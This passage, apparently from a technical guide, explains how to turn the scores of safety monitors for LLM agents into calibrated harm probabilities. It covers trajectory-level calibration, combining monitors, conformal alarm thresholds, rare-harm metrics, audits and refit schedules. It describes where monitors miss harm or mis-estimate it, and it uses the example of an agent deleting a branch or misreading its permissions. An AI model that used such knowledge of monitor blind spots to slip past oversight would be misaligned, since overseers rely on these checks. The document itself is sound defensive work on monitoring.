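Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) state in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, in general, calibrated steps do not imply a calibrated trajectory. They also found that errors at different steps were coupled in traces from four models with budgets of up to 50 steps. This is expected, since each step builds on the agent's own earlier output. Their labels concern mistakes rather than harm, but an agent that has misread its permissions at step 3 will probably still be misreading them at step 4.

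The same uncertainty affects false alarms. By Gao's bounds, a false alarm rate of 5% per step could mean anything from 5% to 50% over ten steps. More step-level test data can't narrow that range, so the developer has to measure false alarms per task.

The safest remedy is to fit a calibration map to labels for whole trajectories. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this for task success, turning the token log-probabilities of an entire run into one calibrated number. The main obstacle, as the paper notes, is that labelled trajectories are slow and expensive to collect.

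A more detailed approach uses the likelihood ratio of the whole score history:

LR(s₁, …, sₜ) = P(s₁, …, sₜ | harmful) / P(s₁, …, sₜ | benign)

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called e-valuator that estimates this ratio. For each step t, e-valuator trains a separate classifier on the scores up to that step, converts its output to odds and divides by the prior odds in the calibration data. Multiplying the result by the deployment's prior odds would give the odds of harm, which can be converted to a probability. The drawback is that every step needs its own classifier and enough labelled trajectories that reach that step.

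### Adding evidence from two monitors

For two monitors, Bayes' rule gives

logit(p) = logit(π) + ln LR₁(s₁) + ln LR₂(s₂ | s₁)

where π is the base rate. The last term is the likelihood ratio of the second score among actions that already have the first. The developer can replace it with the second monitor's ordinary ln LR₂(s₂) only if the two scores are independent among harmful actions and also among benign ones.

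Under the Platt map, the branch deletion has a likelihood ratio of 8.3. If a second, independent monitor also gave it 8.3, the odds would be 8.3²/999 and the probability 6.5%. If the second monitor were a copy of the first, the same calculation would still give 6.5%, but the correct probability would be the original 0.83%. Real pairs of monitors fall somewhere between these two cases. Elkan notes that classifiers that assume independence tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, though they mostly rank cases correctly.

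A related mistake is to add the two monitors' final log-odds. Each already includes the base rate, so the sum counts it twice and gives the branch deletion a 0.007% probability of harm, far below either monitor's own estimate.

Monitors meant to score different inputs can still rely on some of the same evidence. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe responses with safe prompts and then with unsafe ones, and instructed guard models to classify only the response. Qwen3Guard's flag rate was 42 percentage points higher with the unsafe prompts, and LLaDA-Guard's was 6 points higher. Adding Qwen3Guard's evidence about a response to a separate score for the prompt would therefore count much of the evidence from the prompt twice.

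To check for overlap, the developer can compute the correlation between the two scores separately among benign and among harmful actions. (Across all actions together, two good monitors will correlate simply because both detect harm.) In most cases it is easier to let the data set the weights:

logit(p) = a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂ + b

Fitting this by log loss on the calibration set gives overlapping monitors smaller weights, and the base-rate correction then applies to b as before.

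### Bounding an error rate instead

Some developers need only an alarm with a known error rate. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses a threshold that keeps an expected loss, such as the share of harmful cases missed, below a chosen limit. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to language models in a method known as CRC Monitor, which raises an alarm as soon as any step crosses the threshold. For a suspicion score, the rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

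(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where k is the number of false alarms among n benign calibration trajectories and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The added 1 allows for the chance that the calibration set was a lucky one.

If each action in the running example counts as one unit, a limit of 1% permits 15 false alarms among the 1,600 benign actions. The developer can bound missed harm the same way. A limit of 10% permits 39 misses among the 400 harmful actions. If scores are spread evenly within each band, this puts the threshold in the mid-20s, and the monitor would then flag about 44% of benign actions.

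The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. With no false alarms, 19 benign trajectories can support a 5% limit on the false alarm rate. Gao calculates that a stricter guarantee, which holds for 95% of calibration sets, needs 59. In one of Gao's tests only 23 were available, so no threshold qualified and the monitor had to abstain.

One advantage of conformal risk control over a harm probability is that it doesn't need the base rate. A false-alarm rate covers only benign cases, so it stays the same when harm becomes rarer. But for that reason, a reviewer can't tell from the rate alone how likely an alarm is to be true. If 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful, a 1% limit allows about 1,000 false alarms, alongside at most 100 true ones.

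The method also assumes that calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. Gao's calibration rule for AgentDojo was different and stricter, but it makes the same assumption. Thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set.

Schirmer and colleagues found that CRC Monitor, their single-threshold method, was competitive with e-valuator on mathematical reasoning and raised alarms earlier. On conversations with people who were trying to provoke harmful answers, however, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the paper, reports detection rates of 32% for CRC Monitor and 54% for e-valuator with a 20% false-alarm limit. CRC Monitor raised its alarms after about a quarter of the conversation, and e-valuator after just over half. When single scores are weak, it seems worth using the earlier scores as well, although the alarm comes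 later.

### Weaknesses of ECE when harm is rare

Once the probabilities are in use, the developer has to check them against fresh labels. ECE is a poor measure for this because it averages the error over all actions, and nearly all of them are benign. In the running example, 2.8% of deployment actions score 80 or more, and their true average harm probability is 1.2%. If the map gave them a probability of 12%, ten times too high, ECE would rise by only 0.3 percentage points. A map that gave every action a probability of zero would have a lower ECE, at 0.1%.

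The bins are also a problem, because with ten bins of equal width, every score up to 98 falls in the bin from 0 to 10%. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out within a bin, and almost all of this deployment's predictions fall in that one bin. *TCE* (2023) reports that the scale of such measures also depends on how common each class is, so ECE on a balanced benchmark can't be compared with ECE in deployment. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* adds that ECE tends to fall as the sample grows, even when calibration stays the same.

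### Log loss against a constant forecast

A better summary is the log loss, compared with that of a forecast that gives every action the base rate. At 1 in 1,000, the expected values are:

| Forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1% for every action | 0.0079 |
| Harmful shares of the five bands, corrected for the base rate | 0.0069 |
| The same shares without the correction | 0.177 |

The corrected map is 13% better than the constant, while the uncorrected map is 22 times worse, although both produce the same ranking. A map that does no better than the constant on fresh labels is harmful, regardless of its AUROC.

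The comparison needs a confidence interval. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compute one for the difference between two forecasts' scores and express no preference when it includes zero. In the running example, the corrected map's advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about a dozen harmful actions had been labeled, which would take some 12,000 labels on randomly sampled actions.

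The Brier score is less suitable because it depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the true probability. Serafini and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.1%, about the estimated chance of a large earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the one in 2009. On average, a forecast of zero scores better than any forecast above 0.2%. *The problem with the Brier score* makes the same criticism using a 10% event, for which a forecast of 0 scores better than a forecast of 25%.

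That preference is expensive at the prices used here. If the true probability is 0.1%, a forecast of 0.3% leads the developer to review the action, at an average cost of $50, while a forecast of zero leads the developer to allow it, at an average cost of $100. The Brier score ranks the forecast of zero higher. Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score because the log loss can be infinite, but Platt scaling never returns exactly 0 or 1, so that objection matters little here.

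### Counting harms in score bands

The developer can find where a map is wrong, which neither score shows, by comparing predicted and observed totals in each score band, just as for each type of task.

Suppose reviewers label 2,000 random actions with scores around 76, where the map gives 0.45%. It predicts 9 harmful ones. If the map is right, any count from 4 to 15 is unremarkable. Two other results would be informative:

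| Harmful actions found | Chance of a result this extreme if 0.45% is right | 95% exact interval for the true share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.012% to 0.36% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.61% to 1.5% |

Finding 2 harmful actions would show that the map's probabilities are too high at these scores, probably by a factor of four or five, though the data allow anything from 1.2 to 37. Finding 20 would show that they are too low, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.4. Reviewing is still the cheapest choice at the best estimates of 0.1% and 1%, so neither error would change how these actions are handled. The developer should correct the map anyway, because totals depend on it, as would decisions after any change in prices.

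The highest scores are worth checking separately, because the decision to block depends on them and the two Platt maps disagree most there. If reviewers read 35 actions with a score of 99 and found none harmful, the chance of that result would be 0.4% under the log-odds map, which puts the probability of harm at 14% per action, and 51% under the raw-score map, which puts it at 1.9%.

For long tasks, the developer should also check the probabilities separately by step number. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all points in a run can hide overconfidence that appears only late in the run. In their tests, an agent's stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

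### Confident errors

The September 2026 comparison of guard models by Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all examples that each model got wrong with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard, the best at ranking unsafe text, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard. The harmless prompts in the comparison, such as questions about how to kill a mosquito, are the part most like a deployment in which nearly everything is benign. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged 20% of these prompts and WildGuard 23%, while Llama Guard 3, a weaker classifier overall, flagged 5%.

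This comparison is a reason to convert a monitor's scores even when the monitor tops a leaderboard. It does not show how well these guards could do after conversion, because it used their raw outputs without a calibration map and the paper's own model came out best.

It makes more sense to count confident errors on the evaluation set, before correcting for the base rate, and to count false alarms and misses separately. After the correction, the branch deletion has a 0.83% probability of harm, which is 99% confidence that it is safe. If it turns out to be harmful, it counts as a confident error, even though a calibrated monitor should be wrong on about 1 in 120 such actions. Nearly every harmful action in the running example would be counted as a confident error in this way.

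### When to refit

Some changes call for a new map immediately, and others only for a closer look. A reasonable schedule for the running example is this:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New monitor model, prompt or decoding settings | Rescore the calibration set and refit before release |
| New definition of harm | Relabel, then refit |
| New agent model, tool or type of task | Treat the old probabilities as provisional and label a fresh sample |
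| Every week: the share of actions scoring 80 or more moves well away from 2.8% | Test whether benign scores have shifted |
| Every month: a band's count is very unlikely under the map | Refit the intercept, and the slope only if there are enough harmful actions |
| About 10 new harmful actions since the last fit | Refit the intercept and re-estimate the base rate |

The intervals are rules of thumb. With ten harmful actions, the overall level of the probabilities can be estimated only to within about 30% (one standard error), so refitting after every new case would mostly fit noise. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Testing five bands every month makes 60 tests a year, and at the 5% significance level a perfectly calibrated map would fail up to three of them on average. A 0.5% significance level reduces that to about one failure in three years.

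Like the calibration set, the labels for these checks must include actions that the system allowed.

### What to report beside a harm probability

A bare "0.83%" is almost impossible to check or reuse. Gao asks for eight items with any claim about a monitor, among them the exact target, the moment at which the monitor reads the case and the unit on which a false alarm counts. For a harm probability, a short record is enough. The branch deletion's might read:

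| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Probability | 0.83%, or 0.40% to 1.5% over the range of base rates |
| Event | The command would destroy work that the user did not ask to delete, in the judgment of one reviewer |
| Unit and timing | A single action, scored before it runs |
| Population | Actions that reach the monitor in this deployment, from the current agent model |
| Base rate | 0.1%, with a 95% interval of 0.048% to 0.18%, from 10 harmful actions in a random 10,000 |
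| Calibration set | 2,000 labelled actions, 400 of them harmful, with a list of the kinds of harm included |
| Monitor and map | Model version and prompt; Platt scaling on log-odds, logit(p) = 1.05·x − 6.61 |
| Dates | When the developer fitted the map, audited the base rate and last compared predicted with observed harm |

If the developer has a second map from scores to probabilities that fits the evaluation data about as well, the record should also include the probability it gives, especially for scores near the top of the range.
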